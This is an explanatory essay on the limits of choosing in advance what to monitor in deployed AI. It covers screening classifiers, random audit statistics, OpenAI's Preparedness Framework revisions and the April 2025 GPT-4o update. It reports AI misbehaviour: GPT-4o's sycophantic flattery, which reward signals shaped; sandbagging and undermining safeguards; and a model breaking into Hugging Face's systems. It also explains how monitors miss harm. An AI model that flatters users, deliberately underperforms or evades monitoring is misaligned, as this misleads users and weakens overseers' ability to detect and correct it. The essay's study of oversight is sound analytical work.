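# How choosing in advance what to watch limits oversight of AI deployment

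## What a watchlist is and the ways it can miss harm

Oversight of deployed AI means checking what an AI system does once people are using it. Tests before release show only part of this, because developers run them in controlled settings and the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives three purposes for watching a system after release. One is to confirm that it works as expected in real conditions. The other two concern things nobody knew to look for: tracking unforeseen outputs and finding unexpected effects of putting the system into new settings.

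A large AI service handles far more conversations than its staff could read, so reviewers work from a watchlist: the risk categories, domains, customers or workloads that a developer, regulator or outside evaluator chooses in advance. Harm that arises elsewhere can be fully recorded on a server without coming to the attention of anyone able to act on it. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues listed "what to monitor" among the field's open questions.

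### From use to report

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a forged invoice. The request and the answer are the first stage, use. Logging then records what the system did, whether or not anyone ever examines the record. Next, a screening classifier, a model that scores each conversation or action for listed kinds of harm, selects what goes to review. In review, a person or an automated investigator able to act on the record examines it. The reviewer may do nothing, warn the user or close the account. In a few cases, the developer reports the matter to the police, a regulator or another outside party.

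Microsoft publicly describes this path for the AI models it hosts for business customers. Classifiers check prompts and answers for the categories of harm in the company's content rules and score their severity. Microsoft combines those scores with algorithms that detect suspicious patterns in a customer's usage. When these signals suggest abuse, the system may select a sample of that customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample first, and employees review it further where necessary. They can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.

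Earlier choices limit what each step of monitoring can detect. The categories in the content rules determine what the classifier scores. The equivalent for a whole company is its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with such a framework and found that the documents focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, though some developers consider other risks.

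A watchlist can also be organized by domain. Some regulators sort AI systems by sector or level of risk and set the degree of scrutiny accordingly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a system wrongly classed as low risk, or tied too closely to one sector, gets the wrong scrutiny from then on. General-purpose models are harder to sort because the same model may draft contracts and answer medical questions.

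Monitoring can also vary by customer and workload. Microsoft lets approved customers switch to modified monitoring, in which it doesn't store their prompts for abuse monitoring or have people read them, though automated review may continue. A developer might also screen its public chatbot closely but not screen overnight batch jobs or the coding agents its own staff use.

### Five ways to miss harm

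Harm can slip past such a system in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

1. The category is not on the list. A developer screens for weapons, hacking and child abuse, while its chatbot gives hundreds of tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction.
2. The category is on the list, but the classifier recognises only some forms of it. A classifier trained on English phishing emails gives a low score to a Tagalog phone script for the same fraud.
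3. The harm shows only across many conversations. A man asks about a woman's gym timetable on Monday, her car on Wednesday and tracking tags on Friday, in three separate chats.
4. The customer or workload is outside review. A debt collector whose contract forbids the developer to keep its data runs a bot that threatens people.
5. A reviewer reads the case, but it falls below the threshold for reporting. The user boasts of poisoning a neighbour's dog, and the reviewer closes the account and tells nobody, because the rule requires a threat to a person.

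The tenants' case is an unlisted harm, a kind of harm that no item on the watchlist covers. The Tagalog script is a false negative, a harmful case that the screening passes as harmless. The two need different fixes. More training data in more languages would probably raise the Tagalog script's score, but it would not help the tenants, because nobody built a classifier for legal deadlines. The developer could improve every classifier it has without learning that the tenants' problem exists. More training data would also not help with the poisoned dog, where the screening worked but the reporting rule stopped the case.

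Past incidents can help identify items missing from a watchlist, but the record of them is skewed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that drew the most public attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. A watchlist built from such a database would tend to have the same bias.

### Why developers keep lists anyway

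The most basic reason for using a watchlist is labour. If a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, 10 million conversations take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for some 170 people. Some services would produce another 10 million within days. Automated tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which finds patterns across conversations, greatly reduce the reading time, but someone still has to decide what to do about the results.

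A watchlist also produces false alarms, even with a good classifier. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers must then work through roughly a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and if they rush or make a mistake, someone can lose an account or have a private conversation read for no reason. Each item added to the list adds more false alarms.

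Banks have faced this problem for years because the law requires them to look for money laundering in their customers' payments. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, describes "defensive" reports, which a bank files to protect itself from its regulator and which are unlikely to help the police. Monitoring more widely can make the whole system less effective if the people who receive the reports stop reading them carefully. But reducing false alarms doesn't always mean missing more harm. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, found that some banks had sorted their customers into badly chosen groups. This produced more false alarms, and the regulator warned that it could also leave some of the higher risks unmonitored.

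Privacy is the reason that most directly protects users. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies paste in source code and unpublished accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that overly broad monitoring could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary activity. A rule like Microsoft's, which lets staff open only flagged material, protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the staff who investigate abuse from sampling unflagged conversations at random to see what the flags missed.

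Finally, some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are so severe that developers should prioritize watching for them before they ever happen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models, including real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Naming a risk also makes it measurable, because a test has to look for something specific. A team can write a test for help with pathogens and set a threshold, and an outsider can check whether the team kept to it.

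These are good reasons, and together they make some kind of list unavoidable, but they don't show how much a developer's list misses. Complaints and incident reports reveal some of the missed cases, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. To measure how much the list misses, the developer has to read some of the material it chose to leave out.

### What a random audit can measure

A random audit sample is a set of records drawn at random from those the screening did not flag. Reviewers read them to estimate how much the screening misses. Suppose a service has 10 million unflagged conversations, and reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 and find none harmful. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged conversations are harmful, which could still be as many as 10,000 conversations.

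The limit comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of the conversations is harmful, a single random draw is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws are all harmless, giving a clean sample, with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean sample becomes less likely as *p* rises, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which it would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

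The same reasoning gives the chance that a sample includes a rare harm. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations occurs about 100 times in the 10 million. A sample of 3,000 contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000, or about 3%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the reviewers must read about 300,000 conversations. The table shows the total reading time at two minutes per conversation.

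| Conversations read, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful conversations still possible in 10 million | Chance of meeting a 1-in-100,000 harm | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.3% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 3% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 95% | 10,000 hours |

The method works very well for common misses. If 1% of the unflagged conversations were harmful, reading 3,000 would turn up about 30 of them, and after a hundred hours of work the developer could put the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. It is close to useless for rare misses unless the developer can read as many conversations as in the last row, and the severe harms at the top of most watchlists are presumably rare. The size of the service hardly affects the percentages, but it does affect how many conversations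 they represent. If the developer sampled 3,000 conversations from a billion and found no harmful ones, there could still be as many as a million in the full set.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. Their instructions matter just as much. Reviewers who work from the classifier's list will find the listed harms it missed but overlook the tenants with the wrong deadline. They need an open question, such as whether the conversation could have hurt anyone. Even then, the man with the tracking tags looks harmless in any single chat, and the debt collector's records are not available to sample.

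### The same test in courts and banks

Lawyers have used random audits of this kind for years. In an American civil suit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and with millions of files the lawyers search by keyword or use software to rank the documents. The documents left behind by the search are called the "null set", and the share of them that is relevant is called the "elusion". The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) settled a dispute over this test in a suit about the price of a drug. The plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to sample its null set at 95% confidence with a 2% margin of error, and the manufacturer objected to the expense. The judge found the sample reasonable and proportionate, and noted that the company had offered no evidence of the burden.

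The standard formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents for those settings, however large the pile. If none of the sampled documents is relevant, there could still be about 1,250 relevant documents in every million discarded, by the rule of three. A court can accept that because it does not expect perfection and most missed emails make no difference to the case.

Another order from the same court, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), describes the method in more detail. It requires a check of 3,000 documents in a price-fixing case against chicken producers. When software has done the sorting, 2,000 of these are drawn at random from the documents it excluded, and the rest come from documents that reviewers had already marked relevant or irrelevant. A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 without being told which group each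 came from, so that earlier decisions don't influence the new ones. The number of relevant documents the software missed is estimated by multiplying the share of relevant documents in the 2,000 by the size of the excluded pile. Four relevant documents in a sample from a pile of a million would mean about 2,000 missed. The order treats finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents as consistent with an adequate search, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates. An AI developer would do well to copy this requirement, because one conversation showing an unlisted kind of harm may matter more than ten variants of a known fraud.

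Banks use a similar test that takes less work, called below-threshold testing. Investigators read a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert from the monitoring software. This finds more missed cases per hour than reading at random, because missed cases are more common near the alert threshold, but it doesn't estimate how many lie further below it. HKMA lists it as a method that the banks it reviewed commonly used.

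A bank that tests transactions below its alert threshold can stop testing if the results are unwelcome. From at least 2009, U.S. Bank set the number of alerts to suit a staff of about 30 investigators, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In November 2011 the bank's own staff concluded that, over the past year, half of the below-threshold transactions they had tested had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the threshold, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. When it later re-examined just six months of activity, it found grounds for 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 reports, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

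Below-threshold testing had worked for the transactions that the bank's software monitored, but it could not have caught suspicious money transfers that people without an account made at the bank's branches. The bank never ran those transfers through the software, although an internal memo ranked them among its riskiest products. According to FinCEN, the suspicious ones totaled more than $12 million in the six months that the bank later examined.

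## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: how risks enter and leave a developer's list

Omissions like U.S. Bank's are easier to spot when the rules for choosing what to watch are public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published a frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for deciding what to test for. It has published more than one version, so an outsider can see a risk being added to the list and later removed, most clearly in the case of persuasion.

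### The list of 2023

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research. OpenAI committed to rating each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower.

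For persuasion, a model rated "low" was about as convincing as a poor article, and one rated "medium" was about as convincing as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a typical stranger. A "high" model would match what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections, and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI was worried because strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and a model could supply it at almost no cost.

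OpenAI also sketched eight tests. One would compare how many people changed their minds after reading political articles by a model and by human writers. Another would compare donations to charity, and a third would check whether the model could persuade OpenAI's employees to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. OpenAI's first example of how its rules could delay a release was a model with a high persuasion rating.

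OpenAI admitted that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore gave its Preparedness team the ongoing job of looking for unlisted catastrophic risks, arguing for adding them and including the results in a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The document gave little detail on how the team would search, beyond following new research and watching for misuse.

### The five criteria of 2025

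In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta. It introduced five criteria for a Tracked Category, OpenAI's name for a risk area that the framework requires it to measure and guard against. A risk must meet all of them:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
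- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** the harm was not already possible on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a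 High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

OpenAI made another five areas Research Categories. It studies them because they could contribute to severe harm, but they don't yet meet the criteria. They include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI promised to work out how these risks might lead to harm, develop tests for them and publish summaries where feasible.

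| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked separately |
| Long-range autonomy; self-replication | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Categories |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research Category |
| Sandbagging; undermining safeguards | No separate category | Research Categories |
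| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Risks not yet on any list | Standing search | No standing search |

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to change the list. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, reviews proposed changes and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year. The new version's log of 12 changes omits the end of the standing search for unknown risks.

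### Why persuasion came off

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. It thought many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws that let people see where a picture or video came from. It also restricted the framework to risks that met its definition of severe harm, and wrote that persuasion did not fit the five criteria, without going through them one by one.

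Persuasion presumably fell short on severity, since it meets the other criteria fairly well. In 2023 OpenAI had described how a persuasive model might affect elections and sketched ways to measure it. The "net new" criterion takes cost into account, and low cost was the original worry. An election result is also hard to reverse, although a slow drift in opinion might be neither sudden nor permanent. But the definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election need not kill anyone or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 even though its definition of a catastrophe used much the same measures, but in 2025 it began to require that a risk meet the definition before being tracked.

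*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, says OpenAI will instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated campaigns to sway the public).

These measures can catch things a laboratory test can't, such as a network of fake accounts. But none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model. They also deal mainly with people who misuse the product. Investigators looking for propagandists could easily overlook a model that influences ordinary users by itself, like the GPT-4o update OpenAI released later that month without a test for flattery.

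Parts of the old persuasion category survive. In 2023 it included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information, such as a password. Social engineering is now part of long-range autonomy, and deception is part of another Research Category, undermining safeguards. The framework has no category for a model that changes the minds of large numbers of voters.

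Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected strongly to the removal of persuasion in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought its inclusion was one of the best things about the first version, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old "critical" level, which described a model that can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. His main complaint was that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. He also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log, which he found incomplete.

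### What two experiments from 2026 add

Since OpenAI made the change, it has grown harder to doubt that models will become much more persuasive than people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The donations result closely resembles a test that OpenAI sketched in 2023. On the old scale, a model that beats professionals exceeds the description of "medium", which was the level of a typical person. It is unclear whether such a model has reached "high", because OpenAI never defined a "country-wide change agent" numerically. Under the old rules, a high rating would have blocked release until safeguards lowered it.

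Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), tested a different fear, that a chatbot might quietly change its users' politics over time. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

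The small covert effect is reassuring about hidden steering, at least on one policy and over two months, and it gives some support to OpenAI's decision not to treat persuasion like a biological weapon. The 21-point effect is much less reassuring, although to use it, a campaign would first have to get people to have the conversation.

Neither experiment shows that persuasion belongs among the Tracked Categories as OpenAI defines them. The researchers did not measure deaths or economic ruin, and a large change of opinion in a study falls far short of either. The experiments do show that researchers can measure models' persuasive ability and that it is already considerable. A Research Category needs only the potential to contribute to severe harm, and a model that can out-argue experts seems to have that potential. On this evidence, OpenAI can defend taking persuasion off the tracked list, but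 Mowshowitz was right that it should have stayed in the framework as a subject of research.

### How manipulation returned through the law

Other developers list different risks. SaferAI, a research organisation, compared the frameworks of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that only Google DeepMind covered all four areas examined: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI research by machines and harmful manipulation. Meta's framework includes widespread economic damage from scams, but under cybersecurity. Most companies that leave out a risk such as manipulation don't explain why.

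In Europe, developers no longer decide entirely for themselves which risks to assess, because the code of practice under the EU AI Act names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI has therefore included it in a second list, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. This framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference. Its threshold for severe harm is also far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts as severe harm.

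However, OpenAI says much less about manipulation than about the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of those three and describes three tiers of capability for each. Manipulation gets only a short paragraph, without tiers, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new. It is strange to call the area new, since OpenAI had published four levels and eight sample tests for manipulation in 2023.

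OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. This is quite convincing for influence operations, because their success depends on who posts the material, where and how often. A developer can see some of that in its users' accounts but none of it in a test of the model. Monitoring is less useful for finding out whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. A test could measure that before release, and OpenAI could then decide how closely to monitor.

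### Severe risks without a test

Tests existed for persuasion, but the risk did not meet the severity criterion. Nuclear weapons clearly meet it, yet OpenAI moved them from the tracked list to the Research Categories, mainly because the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified and the company therefore cannot fully study the risk. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

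A model that crosses a threshold in a Tracked Category must wait until its safeguards are good enough, but Research Categories have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. For nuclear risks, the response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires an additional report on safeguards only if the model has already reached High or Critical in one of the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do, but it has not committed to stopping a release at any level of nuclear capability.

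There is a good reason for the "measurable" criterion. If OpenAI promised to stop at a certain level of nuclear capability but could not recognise that level, staff would have to judge by impression whether a model had reached it, under pressure to release, and no outsider could check their decision.

The criterion also leaves uncertain risks under the weaker rules when no test for them exists. By contrast, where OpenAI has a threshold and the tests are inconclusive, it has sometimes assumed the worst and treated a model as having crossed the threshold. It can only take that precaution for risks that already have a threshold. A company can also avoid a binding commitment by not developing a test. OpenAI's promise to work on tests for its Research Categories partly answers this worry, but it doesn't cover persuasion or risks that nobody has named.

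### How well 12 developers look for new risks

The SaferAI study gives some idea of how common this gap is. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

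The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop these practices. But a company that adopted the best commitment already in use on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

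Scores were much lower for commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody had identified before. All 12 developers scored 10% or less, and most scored close to zero. OpenAI was among them, although it had the highest score, 63%, for coverage of known risks. Its 2023 framework would probably have scored better on unknown risks because it contained an explicit promise to search for them.

Stelling and colleagues also looked at what happens after release. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on having a way to add newly discovered risks to their assessments. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it had committed to designing new tests when its experts identified new threats and had allowed for new areas of risk. But Meta's process starts only once a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, and a model might do a lot of damage before then.

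These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic, for instance, had described open-ended testing for unexpected harms in 2022, but got no credit for it because the practice was not in its framework. xAI, by contrast, had promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Companies also get credit for having a process whether or not it is any good, and the scoring involves a fair amount of judgement. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

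The study shows that almost none of the developers has promised to look for new risks, so outsiders have no commitment to hold them to if they don't look. It can't show that developers fail to notice those risks.

### The framework since August 2026

The strongest evidence in favour of OpenAI's list is how the company responded to a risk on it, cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all the model's work as an agent. OpenAI had written the threshold long before it had a model that might cross it, so its staff did not first have to argue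 about what would count as dangerous.

Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed "a broader approach" that extended beyond the current framework. Before the Astra announcement, another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) described the change as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, while OpenAI used the word "evolve".

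The changes OpenAI described concern how it monitors, aligns and secures models, especially during training. They would widen the range of activity it watches, but not obviously the range of harms it looks for. OpenAI didn't mention persuasion or a renewed search for unknown risks in its statement.

It is also unclear who would do that searching. The 2023 framework gave the job to the Preparedness team. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

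On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, still judged under the framework of April 2025. OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards in November, but no third version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, almost 20 months after the second. OpenAI promised only to review the framework each year and "potentially" update it, so the lack of a new version doesn't necessarily break that promise.

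## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release with no test for flattery

Nine days after publishing the framework that left out persuasion, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. The company had checked the update in several ways before release but had no test for flattery.

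Researchers call the behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Much of it does little harm, but people also ask chatbots whether to quit a job or stop taking a medicine. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes research in which models agreed with false mathematical statements after prompting from a user. It also collects users' reports about the April update. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Complaints are a poor way to find such cases, because the person at risk may be happy with the answer.

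### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*, and reported that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

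OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's personality. Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a long account of the failure.

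The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answer is rated highest when the signals point to different answers.

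The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. In an invented example, someone submits a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but 0.4 on the thumbs signal, because people dislike criticism. A gushing answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's total is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* and the gushing answer's is 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58 at *w* = 0.2 but loses by 0.60 to 0.70 at *w* = 0.5. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.375, and near that point a small change in the weight reverses which answer the model learns to prefer, even though nobody set out to make it flatter users.

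OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. Changes to memory and fresher training data may also have contributed, although each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't give how the reward signals were weighted or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings mattered.

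### What each check could see

OpenAI's checks at the time included A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. They also included red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

| Check | What it covered | Why it could miss flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None of them measured sycophancy |
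| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its manner | Staff could notice anything, but had only impressions to report |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A flattered user need not be malicious or raise a dangerous subject |
| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, known harms and possible new risks | OpenAI reserved them for the most advanced models, and red teaming also for risky new products |
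| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users may like being flattered |

Red teaming was the only formal check whose stated aim was to uncover new risks. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it probably didn't red team it. Flattery was also not one of the framework's Tracked Categories.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If training on those ratings had taught the model to flatter users, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

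That left the staff who had talked to the model, and accounts differ on what they reported. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but didn't name it in its formal feedback. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but the release process had no category for it and no measurement of it to weigh against the good results. OpenAI relied on the good results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

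### Whether a test would have been enough

OpenAI could have tested the update for flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. If the update had scored poorly, the people deciding on the launch would have found it harder to dismiss the testers' worry.

But a poor score stops a launch only if somebody has decided that it should. OpenAI already tested for hallucination, where a model makes things up, and for deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. Adding a test for sycophancy also doesn't help detect the next problem that nobody has thought to measure.

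OpenAI's decision had some justification at the time. Expert testers can probably find something to dislike in most new models, so few updates would come out if any unease could stop a release. Staff could also end up imposing their own taste on people who use the product for different things.

It would have been sensible for OpenAI to treat the unease as a reason to look further. It had conversations from the A/B test, and reviewers could have read 300 of them at random, asking whether the answers were good for the user. HH's flattery was so common that users noticed it at once, so reviewers would very likely have spotted it in about ten hours, though with some loss of privacy for users. The missing test was easier to fix, but OpenAI's greater mistake was giving so little weight to a concern that had no number behind it.

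### What OpenAI added and how long it took

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, reliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' judgement. The second promise matters more because it also covers problems that don't yet have a test.

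| Date | Change | Time since the April rollout | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Promises on sycophancy tests and blocking launches | 1 week | Users' complaints |
| 7 August 2025 | Published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 | 15 weeks | The April failure |
| 27 October 2025 | Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies added to standard release tests | 6 months | Users' reports, research and the April failure |
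| 14 May 2026 | Safety notes carried from one conversation to another | Just over a year | Risks that no single conversation revealed |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. This kind of check could have caught the sycophancy in HH. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluation relied on similar scoring, the model may partly have learned to score well, much as HH had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings.

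The tests for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, took longer, although OpenAI employees had already seen people become dependent on Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology, in 2020. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said the harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

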